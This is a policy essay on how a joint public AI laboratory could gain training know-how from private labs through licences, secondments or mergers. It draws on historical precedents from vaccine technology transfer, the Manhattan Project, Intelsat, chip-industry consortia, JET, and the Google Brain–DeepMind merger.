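In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. *Our project, your problem?* (Herder, Benavides and Habibi, 2024) reports that Afrigen's original budget assumed an established manufacturer would teach it. Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac were not interested. "They didn't even want to talk," Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, told the researchers.

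Afrigen based its vaccine on Moderna's, whose genetic sequence was public. Moderna had also promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic. Afrigen's scientists made a laboratory version in two months, as Cullinan (2022) reported in *Despite Moderna Withholding Tech Transfer, Afrigen Makes mRNA COVID Vaccine*. But they didn't know Moderna's ratios for the fatty particles that enclose the mRNA, the conditions for mixing them, or some of the standard operating procedures. Terblanche said they would have to experiment until they got it right, unless a company that had already done so helped them.

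Martin Friede, who coordinated the program for the WHO, told Cullinan he thought the South Africans could have had their own vaccine approved in 12 to 18 months if one of the companies with an approved vaccine had shared its technology and data. Without that help, he estimated, it would take at least three years.

Afrigen's project has taken longer. The US National Institutes of Health trained Afrigen's scientists on site, which Devex reported could shorten the project by about three months. The Medicines Patent Pool (2023), the Geneva organization that manages the program with the WHO, described long waits for equipment, trouble finding pharmaceutical-grade raw materials, and little local support from suppliers. Afrigen's vaccine passed its animal toxicology study in April 2025, and the Medicines Patent Pool (2025) stated that the vaccine's earlier animal results were comparable to those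 of commercial mRNA vaccines. In May 2026 South Africa's regulator certified the plant to make material for early clinical trials (Cullinan, 2026, *Failure was Never an Option*). That was 59 months after the WHO chose Afrigen, and the company still had to run human trials.

In Brazil, the Fiocruz health foundation's public vaccine maker, Bio-Manguinhos, was quicker and had AstraZeneca's help. Rosenberg and Antunes (2024), in *Transferência de tecnologia para vacina contra COVID-19*, reconstructed the transfer from contracts and 11 interviews with staff. Bio-Manguinhos and AstraZeneca signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2020 and began to meet weekly. By mid-June AstraZeneca was passing on its methods of analysis. They signed a memorandum of understanding on 31 July 2020 and the transfer contract on 1 June 2021. Bio-Manguinhos's quality control released the first lot made entirely in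 Brazil on 14 February 2022, eight and a half months after the contract and about eighteen and a half after the memorandum.

AstraZeneca trained the Brazilian staff before each new step. The pandemic forced most of the training online, which let more people attend but made it somewhat harder to absorb. Two consultants hired by AstraZeneca also spent about four months at the plant, and stopped coming in person only once they saw that the staff had mastered the process. AstraZeneca withheld some information until the contract was signed, including the details of formulation, filling and quality control of the final product.

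The institute learned the last steps of production first. From March 2021 it delivered vaccine that it had finished from imported active ingredient, while its engineers prepared to make the ingredient themselves. A joint AI laboratory could work in the same order, first running a licensed model, then fine-tuning it, and only later training one from scratch. It would have something useful from the start and gain some practice before the most difficult work.

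The two programs are hard to compare directly. Bio-Manguinhos was already the largest supplier to Brazil's national immunization program, and its staff knew processes similar to AstraZeneca's. Afrigen was starting almost from nothing with a different kind of vaccine, and demand for COVID-19 vaccines collapsed while it worked. Devex reported that Afrigen also had to run its own trials because it couldn't rely on Moderna's data. The gap of about 40 months therefore overstates the value of teaching. It also understates Brazil's advantage, because Bio-Manguinhos was supplying finished doses by the end of its transfer, while Afrigen was only ready to make doses for trials.

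Afrigen made a version in the laboratory in two months, but building a plant that a regulator would certify took years. A joint laboratory that quickly reproduced a private lab's small models could easily and wrongly conclude that it no longer needed the company's engineers, even though it would need them most in the next stage.

### What the contract has to settle

A government can't count on a company wanting to sell. Chan Park, the Medicines Patent Pool's head lawyer, told Herder and colleagues that he has little leverage over a company that already sells the drug he wants to license: "if they say no again, we just have to live with it." A private lab with a valuable product can refuse just as easily, unless governments offer something it needs, such as chips, or threaten to use the law. If the company agrees, the two sides should settle at least five things in writing.

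| Term | What to agree on | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer time | How many people, which ones, for how long, and on whose site | The company sends whoever it can spare |
| Failed-run records | Logs, notes and AI agents' sessions from abandoned runs, plus the right to ask about them | The laboratory pays to repeat old mistakes |
| Updates | How long the company must share improvements, and how soon | The laboratory learns an outdated recipe |
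| Audit | Who may inspect spending, safety tests and security | The client has only the company's word |
| Exit | What happens to copies, staff and permissions if the deal ends or the company changes hands | The laboratory has to stop work when the company leaves |

Contracts for engineers' time may work best if the teaching ends when the laboratory can do the job, as happened in practice with AstraZeneca's consultants. The AI company could receive part of its fee only after the laboratory's own staff had completed a run to an agreed standard. The teachers should also have done the work themselves. In the WHO's program, the Medicines Patent Pool set up its own unit to pass Afrigen's methods on to manufacturers, although the unit had no hands-on experience with them. Amin Khan, who worked with Afrigen and had more than 30 years in the industry, told Herder and colleagues, "You do not have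 a remote group that does tech transfer."

Records of failed runs will be harder to get than working code, because they show where the company wasted money and perhaps where it took risks. Payment by result also helps with this, because a company that earns its fee only when the laboratory succeeds has a reason to mention problems the laboratory didn't ask about.

Updates matter more in AI than in vaccines. Rosenberg and Antunes write that Bio-Manguinhos's earlier transfers often took so long that the technology was obsolete by the time the institute had learned it. A training recipe could become obsolete within a year or two. To stay current, a laboratory needs either long-term rights to the company's improvements or researchers good enough to make their own.

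The company will want something in return, and its conditions may limit what the laboratory can do with other partners. According to Herder and colleagues, Bio-Manguinhos said it could not sign the WHO program's sharing agreement because it already had an exclusive one with AstraZeneca. A joint laboratory that signed an exclusive agreement with one private lab might not be able to combine that lab's methods with another's, and combining methods is one of the better reasons to have a joint laboratory.

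Exit terms have to survive a change of owner. Terblanche told the researchers that she could not know "what will be the next CEO's orientation", and that her only control was to write commitments to public access into Afrigen's agreements. An AI company can also change hands. The joint laboratory should keep its copies, and the right to use and modify them, whoever buys the company. It should also have the right to hire the engineers who taught its staff if the company abandons the work.

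### Laboratories that governments own and companies run

The best-known contractor-run laboratories and plants come from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, persuaded the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plants that would make plutonium. DuPont did not want the business, and agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It gave up its patent rights and intended to leave when the war ended.

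DuPont knew how to build large chemical plants but nothing about reactors, so its engineers worked with University of Chicago physicists who understood them. The physicists reviewed DuPont's drawings, and operators trained on a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge that started up in November 1943. The first full-size reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in September 1944, less than two years after DuPont accepted the job.

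Within about a day the reactor lost power and shut down. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. DuPont's engineers had built in about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists' design required, a margin that some of the Chicago scientists had thought wasteful. Loading the extra channels solved the problem. The project needed both the physicists' understanding of what had gone wrong and the company's habit of building in spare capacity.

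General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in 1946. The government owned the site and many of the operating staff stayed, so production did not have to start again. But DuPont was still hard to replace in some ways, and in 1950 the government asked it to build and run a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, which it did until 1989. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. Most of the staff stayed there too.

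These cases suggest that a public owner can change contractors without dissolving the team, provided that the team belongs to the site. The government can still lose the company's senior managers and wider engineering organization, which is why it went back to DuPont. The cases are weaker evidence about getting know-how out of a private lab, because in 1942 the crucial science was in universities that worked for the government and the company had to learn it, whereas with AI the government would have to learn from the company.

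### How Intelsat took over from Comsat

Intelsat is a closer precedent, because a private company, Comsat, started with most of the relevant know-how and an international body later took over its role. Eleven countries signed the interim agreements in August 1964. Comsat, which the US Congress had authorized two years earlier, represented the United States and managed the system for all the members. It began with 61% of the investment and the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.6%, but it still needed some of the other members' votes on important matters.

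The arrangement worked quickly. Comsat ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, from the American manufacturer Hughes, and it went into orbit in April 1965. By the summer of 1969 the system covered the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. But other members, especially the Europeans, objected that Comsat was manager, majority shareholder and representative of its own government all at once, and that American manufacturers won most of the contracts.

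The members replaced the interim agreements with permanent ones, which came into force in February 1973. These capped any member's vote at 40% and set a timetable for handing over management from Comsat. Comsat would continue technical and operational management under contract for six years, while a secretary general handled finance and administration. A director general took over at the end of 1976 and supervised Comsat's work. When the contract ended in early 1979, Intelsat's own executive staff took over management.

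Intelsat's staff had six years to learn to supervise Comsat, and then to replace it, while Comsat still ran the system. Both organizations had their headquarters in Washington, which must have helped. Intelsat learned to plan, order and operate satellites but not to build them, and it went on buying them from manufacturers. Comsat kept its research laboratories and sold Intelsat technical services after 1979. A joint AI laboratory that followed the same path would become a capable buyer and operator of models, but would still depend on companies to train them.

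MacAskill's Forethought note copies Intelsat's two stages. Its draft treaty is interim, and members would agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Members would have much less opportunity to learn than Intelsat's members did. Satellite technology was still improving in the 1970s, so Intelsat could take over while there was plenty left to manage. If the contractor builds AGI before the members renegotiate, it may already have finished the work they most needed to understand.

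The safeguards in MacAskill's plan mainly protect against one member, the United States, seizing control. Founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically feasible, and their leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. These measures would give the members control over a finished model but would not help them train its successor if the contractor left.

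### Can a client judge work it could not do itself?

Before Bio-Manguinhos dealt with AstraZeneca, it turned down an offer from Pfizer. Sotiris Missailidis, then its head of vaccine innovation, told Herder and colleagues that Pfizer had offered only "fill and finish," in which the local plant puts an imported product into vials, and that in an emergency "you can't guarantee that you have the vaccine when you want it." A license for weights alone would leave the joint laboratory dependent in much the same way, because it could run and adapt the model but the company would decide whether to build another.

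The more serious worry is that a dependent client can't tell good work from bad. If a contractor delivers a disappointing model, the cause could be bad luck, since Mertens and colleagues found huge differences in efficiency between models from the same company. The contractor could also have kept its best engineers for its own products. A client that has never trained a large model has little chance of telling which. It would also struggle to judge whether a request for twice as much compute was reasonable, or whether a safety problem was as hard to fix as the contractor claimed.

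Governments have had trouble overseeing even contractors they know well for decades. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the Energy Department's contractor management on its first list of high-risk programs in 1990, and parts of that work have been on the list ever since. The department oversees the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project, so it has more experience managing contractors than any joint laboratory would.

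The usual reply is that a client can learn to judge work without learning to do all of it. The Chicago physicists could not have built Hanford, but they could check DuPont's drawings and explain why the reactor had stopped. A joint laboratory could employ a group that trains smaller models, reads the contractor's logs and sits in on decisions during large runs. It could also pay someone else to check the results. The WHO's program had a laboratory in Marseille compare Afrigen's vaccine with Moderna's and Pfizer's in hamsters, partly because nobody would have trusted Afrigen's own results. Hiring two contractors for the same job would also help, though at today's prices few governments would pay for two leading training runs.

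A review group seems a good way for the joint laboratory to keep its ability to judge a contractor's work, at least if the group is strong enough that people want to work in it. A group that only reads reports will probably lose its best members to the companies it reviews. Training smaller models would keep its skills current, but its members would also need to join the contractor's large training runs, with the right to ask questions and see the data as it comes in. Most companies would resist that more than an audit of their accounts.

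The reply does less to reduce dependence itself, since a group of skilled reviewers still could not take over a large training run if the contractor walked out. The remedy then depends on the type of deal. If governments own the site and the contract lets the staff transfer, a new contractor can keep most of the team, as General Electric did at Hanford. Under a license, the team leaves with the company, and the joint laboratory has only the people it trained.

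A ban on private training of the largest models would weaken the company's position, because the company could no longer threaten to take its engineers back to similar work. The engineers could still leave for other work, and the company could still refuse to share its older methods. But a government willing to impose such a ban would have most of the bargaining power, and before the ban took effect it could insist on teaching, records and the right to hire the company's staff.

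## Seconding staff for a fixed term

A secondment brings a company's engineers into the joint laboratory for a fixed term, so the laboratory doesn't have to rely only on people the company has trained. The company loses some of its engineers' time but doesn't have to sell anything. The difficulty is persuading it to lend engineers it needs for its own work.

### What a secondment agreement has to settle

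When a private lab lends an engineer to the joint laboratory for two years, she normally remains the company's employee. The company pays her as before, the laboratory reimburses the company, and the laboratory's managers direct her daily work. Somebody also has to appraise her, and the choice matters because whoever decides her next promotion has a strong claim on her loyalty.

The agreement also has to settle who owns the results. Usually the company keeps the code and methods it already owned, and the laboratory owns what the joint team makes. In AI, it is often hard to tell which category a piece of work belongs to. For example, an engineer may improve a data-filtering tool that she wrote for her employer the year before, and both sides could reasonably claim the new version.

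A seconded employee will also remember what she learned at the laboratory. An agreement can forbid her to take files home or reveal other companies' methods, but it can't make her forget them. It could keep her off closely related projects for a few months after she returns, though that would make her less useful to the company that lent her. Companies have little reason to send good staff if they expect them to bring nothing back.

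Her own security depends on the job she returns to. A promise of the same grade and salary may not protect her much if the company has trained two new generations of models while she was away and given her old job to somebody else. She will want the promise to cover the kind of work she does. She will also want her stock to keep vesting, because stock can be a large part of pay at leading AI companies.

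### Japan's VLSI laboratory

Japan's VLSI research association, which ran from 1976 to 1980, is the best-known case of rivals lending staff to a shared laboratory. VLSI, or very large scale integration, means putting a great many circuits on one chip. After rumors in 1975 that IBM would soon launch a computer built from such chips, Japan's governing party pushed five leading manufacturers (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) into the association. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, reconstructed its history from interviews and internal records. The companies disliked the plan but went along with it to get the subsidy, an interest-free state loan of ¥30 billion toward the ¥70 billion budget.

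The association's cooperative laboratory had about 100 researchers. Most were on loan from the five companies, and most stayed for the full four years. The companies argued for half a year about where to put the laboratory before settling on a wing of NEC's research center.

The laboratory's manager, Yasuo Tarui, chose the researchers himself and asked their companies to lend them. He judged people by their academic performance, and most of those he chose were under 40. Tarui, who was himself on loan from a government institute, was a pioneer of Japanese chip research and already knew about 20 of the core researchers, so he could tell who was good. A joint AI laboratory would need a director who knew the private labs' staff equally well, and that person would probably have to come from one of those labs.

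The home companies continued to appraise their researchers by their own standards, though the association sent them each person's working hours and the team leader's opinion. Masato Nebashi, the retired official who ran the association, worried that the researchers would otherwise feel cut off from their employers. Sakakibara thinks the arrangement also let the researchers talk frankly, since nobody in the laboratory was grading them. It could easily have had the opposite effect, because a researcher whose employer sets his pay has a reason to guard its secrets.

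The choice of subject probably prevented that. The companies took about a year to agree on research themes, in meetings that Nebashi said looked like a quarrel. They limited the laboratory to "common and basic technology," mainly ways to draw finer lines on silicon and make better crystals. Work closer to products went to two separate groups of companies, whose laboratories were scattered and exchanged little information. In the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Tarui counts this limit among the reasons the project succeeded.

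Knowledge flowed between rival companies inside the laboratory. Every team mixed people from several companies. The teams reported results to each other once or twice a month, opened their rooms to each other on Saturdays, and drank with Nebashi in the evenings. The project as a whole produced more than 1,000 patent applications, and 16% of them named inventors from different companies. All the researchers returned to their own companies when the project ended.

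It is harder to say what the laboratory did for the industry. Tarui claimed that Japanese chip technology had caught up with IBM's. The Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* credits the program and the commercial phase that followed with Japan's lead in memory chips in the 1980s. But Sakakibara cites an estimate that the project spent a quarter to a third of its money on American equipment, which would have helped the companies even without a shared laboratory. The experience also did not make the companies keen to share. An account published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes virtually no collaboration in the industry during the 1980s.

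The companies lent good people to create new knowledge together, but each kept its own production methods. A joint AI laboratory would be asking private labs to share theirs.

### MCC and SEMATECH

American companies responded to Japan with their own consortia. Twelve of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which settled in Austin, Texas, in 1983 under Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA. Its members were supposed to supply researchers as well as money. Inman told the Philadelphia Inquirer that companies always tend to send whoever is available rather than their best people, and he admitted that some had "undoubtedly" offered their best researchers financial incentives to stay away (Bivens, 1985).

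Inman's solution was to hire from elsewhere. By early 1985 about 60% of MCC's 188 researchers, and six of its seven project directors, had come from companies that were not members. Bivens reported that this gave Inman leverage over the members, several of which were reportedly worried about losing influence.

Hiring from outside may also have made it harder for MCC to get its results to members. Researchers on loan eventually go back to their companies and can show colleagues what they learned, while people MCC had hired from outside had no member company to go back to. Members received exclusive licenses to the technology for three years and set up "receptor groups" to take in the research. According to Washington Technology's *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994), the research often lay unused in those groups, and many members doubted they were getting their money back. The Los Angeles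 Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort* reported in 1986 that members were pressing for faster transfer. Staffing can't be the whole explanation, because Inman said that much of the research was aimed at technologies decades away.

IBM and AT&T, which had two of the strongest research organizations in the industry, did not join MCC, likely because they had little to gain from other companies' information, according to Bivens. Some of the companies that did join had little to offer. The Scientist's *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture* reports that the computer maker NCR paid $100,000 to become a founding member of MCC's superconductivity program because it had never worked on the subject. A little over a year later, NCR and five other original members had left. Because companies with the most to teach have the least reason to join, a voluntary consortium tends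 to attract companies that want to learn.

IBM and AT&T did join SEMATECH, which 14 American companies formed in 1987 to improve how they made chips. The federal government was to contribute about $100 million a year, and the members at least as much. According to *Federal Research*, a 1992 report by the Government Accountability Office, about 60% of SEMATECH's technical staff were members' employees on assignment, nearly the reverse of the proportion at MCC. These assignments generally lasted six months to two and a half years.

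Those people also seem to have been better. The National Academies record that SEMATECH was the first time the industry agreed to put "quality people" into a partnership with government. Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel, left semi-retirement to run it. This suggests the companies took SEMATECH seriously, though nobody seems to have compared the people they sent with the people they kept.

IBM and AT&T each supplied SEMATECH with a chip design and a process to practice on. But members were reluctant to pool their own manufacturing methods, and much of the effort shifted to helping the companies that sold them equipment and materials. Every member bought from those suppliers, so better equipment helped them all without revealing any member's own methods. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991), an earlier review, found that two projects with major suppliers were behind schedule.

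Economists have tried to measure what members gained. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* discusses a study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that membership slightly reduced the share of sales that companies spent on their own research. They took this as a sign that members had stopped duplicating each other's work. The effect was only marginally significant, and *SEMATECH Revisited* finds several problems with the method.

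### JET and the cost of unequal terms

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham in England, is the closest of these cases to a laboratory owned by several governments. Its founders set it up in 1978 for 12 years and extended it three times, to the end of 1999. JET's budget bore the cost of the whole project team, but its members had different employers. The Court of First Instance's *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004) sets out the rules:

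| | Staff from the British host, before October 1998 | Staff from other members, before October 1998 | Secondees under the 1998 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | UK Atomic Energy Authority | European Commission, on a temporary contract | Home organization |
| Pay | The Authority's scale | The Commission's scale, about twice as high | Home scale plus an allowance |
| Who directs the work | JET's director | JET's director | JET's director |
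| After JET | Still employed by the Authority | Home organization takes them back | Still employed at home |

Staff called the promise to take them back the "return ticket," and it was valuable enough that some sought one out. In the Court of First Instance's *Peter Esmond Stott v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), a British division head had obtained an offer of re-employment from a Swedish institute so that he could move to a Commission contract. JET's director told him the letter did not guarantee him a job. When he returned with a firmer one, the director objected on budget grounds. The court ruled that British staff must be as free as their colleagues to change the organization that sent them.

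By then the dispute over pay was more than ten years old. Watts (1992) reported in *Scientists in pay dispute win support* that the 250 British staff earned between £15,000 and £25,000 on average, while their continental colleagues earned between £30,000 and £50,000. The British staff held a series of one-day strikes that summer.

In 1987 the European Court of Justice accepted unequal terms for JET staff, partly because JET was a research project with a limited life. In 1996 the Court of First Instance decided that this justification had lapsed, because JET had lasted far longer than planned and all its staff worked in one team and were promoted on the same criteria, whoever their nominal employer was. Courts might likewise accept unequal terms at a joint laboratory for two or three years, then reject them once governments extend its life.

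A pay dispute with British staff threatened to close the Joint European Torus (JET). Physics Today's *JET's Continuation Could Be Stymied by Old Staff Dispute* reported in July 1999 that several national fusion organizations would not sign a new agreement until the claims were settled. About 18% of the British staff had left in the previous three years. At the end of July, a majority of the 217 British workers accepted a settlement of £16 million, or between £70,000 and £100,000 each, according to Physics World's *British workers at JET accept pay deal* (1999).

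A further group had worked at JET through outside companies, on one-year contracts that JET kept renewing, some for ten years or more. Monckton Chambers' *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007) reports that the court awarded over 100 of them almost £30 million in 2007. Another 110 people lost in *Allen and Others v Commission* because they had claimed too late.

The dispute didn't stop JET's research, and in 1999 JET held the world records for fusion energy and power. JET did lose people over it, though, and the "return ticket" to their home organizations seems to have worked less well than its designers hoped. JET's director told Physics Today that only about a quarter of the Commission-employed staff who had already left had stayed in fusion research. That is one person's estimate, and some of those staff may never have had a home organization to return to. But planners shouldn't assume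 that seconded staff will take what they have learned back to the organization that lent them, even if it has promised them a job.

A joint AI laboratory could easily create a wider pay gap than JET's. If it reimbursed private labs for their engineers' full pay, including stock, those engineers might earn several times as much as its direct hires on public salaries. JET's 1998 rules would not close that gap, because they left everyone on their home employer's pay. The laboratory could pay its own staff much more, though few governments would find that easy to defend, or it could use secondees only for short periods and clearly defined jobs. The plan for JET after 1999 was for home laboratories to send experimenters for six weeks at a time.

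### What the British brought home from Los Alamos

The British scientists who joined the Manhattan Project under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 took home far more know-how than they had brought. Britain had started its atomic research early, but it spent about half a million pounds in 1943, when the Americans already expected to spend over a billion dollars.

*The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) lists 19 members at Los Alamos. The laboratory spread them among its existing groups, and six came to head joint groups. Otto Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, and James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that made an even implosion possible. General Groves said the mission's contribution was substantial but that the United States could have managed without it. Los Alamos did not admit the mission's members to the groups that worked on plutonium preparation,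 chemistry and metallurgy.

The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, so Britain had to manage alone. Brown, in a chapter published by Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the penalty for passing on the secrets could be death. Piccolo (2023) writes in *Los Alamos and the British Mission* that the British scientists could no longer read even their own reports. The last of them left in April 1947. Britain had to rely mostly on what they remembered, along with its own papers and what British scientists had learned from working on reactors in Canada.

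The British government decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. The design was close to the plutonium bomb that Los Alamos had built in 1945. William Penney, who had joined Los Alamos to help with the explosives, led the British work. Fakley writes that when Britain and the United States began to share information again in 1958, they found their weapons had developed in remarkably similar ways.

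Nineteen people helped Britain rebuild the technology in under six years on a much smaller budget, but this is weaker evidence for small secondments than it seems. Fakley was a senior scientist at the British defense ministry and Penney edited his article, so the account may be biased. Any competent team would tend toward similar designs because the physics is the same, so the similarity in 1958 is not good evidence of what the 19 remembered. Britain also knew that the bomb worked, which removed the largest doubt.

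It must have helped that the British scientists at Los Alamos did the work and in some cases managed it, because they learned which problems were hard and how the Americans had solved them. They would presumably have brought back much less if they had read summaries in a liaison office. Britain still had to fill the gaps that Los Alamos had deliberately left in what they learned.

One of the 19 was Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union while he worked there. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, three years before Britain. Groves had relied on British assurances about Fuchs, and a laboratory that accepts secondees depends partly on how well the lender has checked them.

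The lesson for a joint AI laboratory may be to reverse the secondment and place its own staff inside private labs. They would work in the teams that prepare data and run training, so they would do more than reviewers who sit in on a contractor's training runs. Companies would resist for the same reasons that Los Alamos kept the British out of plutonium work, but the joint laboratory would have no trouble getting its people back.

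### Lending AI company staff to governments now

Governments already borrow people from technology companies, mostly for purposes other than training advanced models. The US Defense Department's Public-Private Talent Exchange is a true secondment. By law, the company continues to employ and pay the person, who spends three months to two years at the department, with possible renewals. Criminal conflict-of-interest laws apply as if the person were a government employee, and the company cannot charge the salary to its government contracts.

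The same law forbids the person to see trade secrets, or any other nonpublic information, that would be commercially valuable to the home company. This is sensible for a department that buys from many competing suppliers. But a joint AI laboratory might be meant to combine several private labs' methods, and an engineer from one of them could hardly help with that if she could not see what the others had contributed.

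Civilian agencies have fewer options. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them borrow people from universities and nonprofit research organizations, but not from ordinary companies. An engineer from a private lab who wants to help the government test models usually has to resign or take leave and become a federal employee. If she is on leave with a right to return, US law treats the lab's financial interests as her own, so without a waiver she can't work on a matter that would affect the lab, such as assessing its models, even if she knows them best.

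The Trump administration's US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, follows this pattern of government employment. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mainly early in their careers, for two years. Its partners included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and the plan also allowed managers from partner companies to take leave and join. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time reserve officers. The Army said it would keep them away from work involving their own companies.

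Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, hired some of its senior staff from private labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Hiring avoids the conflict of interest that arises when seconded staff have a job to return to, but the private lab loses the person and has no reason to help with the move.

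These programs show that AI companies will release people for public work, but their organizers have not asked a private lab to lend the team that trains its next model, so it is unclear whether one would.

### Would rivals lend the people who matter?

A private lab has good reasons to refuse to second staff. Engineers who know how to rescue a failing training run are scarce, and two years is a long time in this industry. They might work alongside people from rival companies, who would learn from them and might later recruit them. A company under political pressure to cooperate could send people it can spare and still claim to have done its part, which is roughly what Inman saw at MCC.

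Rivals do sometimes lend good people, as they did to the VLSI laboratory and SEMATECH. In both cases the companies feared an outside competitor more than each other, the government paid a large part of the cost, and the shared work did not extend to the products each company sold. In Japan it also helped that the laboratory's manager asked for people by name. A company asked for volunteers could quietly send its weaker engineers, but to keep back someone he had named, it would have to refuse openly.

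A joint AI laboratory could copy some of these conditions. An outside competitor is the hardest to reproduce, because whether there is one depends on who joins. American private labs might lend staff to a laboratory run by the United States and its allies if they feared Chinese developers enough, and MacAskill's list of founding members would allow for that. A laboratory that included China could not rely on that fear. The partnership of "bridge powers" in the Oxford memo is meant to catch up with its competitors, the American private labs that hold most of the know-how, so it would have to borrow staff from smaller developers such as Mistral, which have less to teach.

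The choice of subject is easier to copy. Private labs could start by seconding staff for work that gives no one a commercial advantage, such as protecting weights from theft or testing models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already prepared to cooperate on testing through SAFA. People who know how to keep very large clusters running might come next. Training recipes would come last, if at all. The laboratory would gain useful staff and learn which engineers it most needed to ask for. But it would still lack the know-how that matters most for training a leading model, so it would also need a license.

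If the joint laboratory had a legal monopoly on training the largest models, private labs would have much less reason to hide their training methods from it or to hold on to their best engineers. But they would also have no comparable job to give those engineers afterward. A secondment is safe for the person who accepts it because she has a post to return to, and under a monopoly that post would involve different work at a company that might be shrinking. Governments could guarantee pay and stock for a few years, but an engineer who could only do her old job at the joint laboratory would really be changing employers. Moving her whole team at once would probably be more honest and easier to plan.

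## Merging labs and moving whole teams

Engineers who move one at a time leave behind the colleagues they rely on. A merger can move a whole team at once, along with its code, records and knowledge of why the code is written the way it is. But a joint laboratory that merged two private labs would have two versions of nearly everything, and it couldn't keep both for long.

### What two labs have to reconcile

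A lab's training code feeds data to the chips, splits the model across thousands of them, saves its progress and tests the result. If a merged lab keeps both codebases, its engineers have to make every improvement twice. If it drops one, the engineers who used it have to learn the other. Experimental results also often don't carry over between codebases. A trick that helped in one may do nothing in the other, where a different setting already has the same effect.

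DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, is a small example of a lab adopting its new owner's tools. Its researchers wrote their programs with a toolkit called Torch until April 2016, when they switched to Google's TensorFlow after several months of rebuilding existing projects in it. Some years later, many of them switched again, to another Google toolkit called JAX. DeepMind had no product to keep running at the time of the first switch, which must have made it easier.

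Differences between chips are another obstacle. Most labs train on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google trains on its own chips (TPUs), and Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's. These chips differ in memory, how they connect to each other and how they round numbers, so engineers have to rework code for each kind. Even running a finished model on several kinds of chip is tricky. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One fault, in the software that translates code for Google's chips, sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the causes.

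Training recipes are hard to combine because each lab has tuned its data, settings and schedule to work together, so parts of one recipe may not work well with parts of another. The merged lab also can't average the weights of two models with different designs. It could train small models with each recipe and keep the better one, but each team would know how to get the most out of its own recipe, which could bias the comparison, and the recipe that works better at small scale might not work better at full size.

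The two labs' leaders have to agree on all of this while each lab has its own project that needs chips. If two equal labs give up one of their two projects and pool their compute, the remaining training run gets twice as much. On the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, that would raise a model's normalized score from 60% to about 65 or 66%. The merged lab would lose all of that gain if the disruption of merging halved its efficiency.

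### Google Brain and DeepMind

The largest merger of AI research teams so far, between Google Brain and DeepMind, took place inside one company. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain, a research group at Google, in 2011. DeepMind kept much of its independence after Google bought it. By 2022, DeepMind had trained the large language models Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's own researchers had trained LaMDA and PaLM. Google seemed slow by comparison after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

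Google announced on 20 April 2023 that it would combine DeepMind and Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. According to a memo published on the day of the announcement (Google DeepMind, 2023), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would run the new unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead its research, with Zoubin Ghahramani reporting to him, and a new scientific board would include people from both sides. Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to its chief executive. Promoting him out of the lab meant that it did not have two heads.

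Compute was a large part of the reason for the merger. Dean told Fortune (2024) that the merger let Google "pool the compute" for one large effort, Gemini, instead of several fragmented ones. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hassabis said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. A joint laboratory is unlikely to be richer than Google, so it would probably face the same choice between one large project and several smaller ones.

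This was about as easy as such a merger can be. The two groups had the same owner and could use the same chips, and researchers in both already worked with JAX. Even so, The Information reported in 2023 that the groups had distinct cultures and code and were settling differences over issues ranging from remote work to programming.

Google launched PaLM 2 three weeks after announcing the merger, too soon for the merger to have contributed much to it. The first joint model, Gemini 1.0, came out on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the announcement. Preparation had begun a little before the announcement, because Hassabis wrote in his memo that the leaders had been coordinating "over recent months." Google claimed that the largest version, Ultra, beat the best published results on 30 of 32 standard tests, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost nine months old when Gemini 1.0 came out.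 Ultra reached the public in February 2024.

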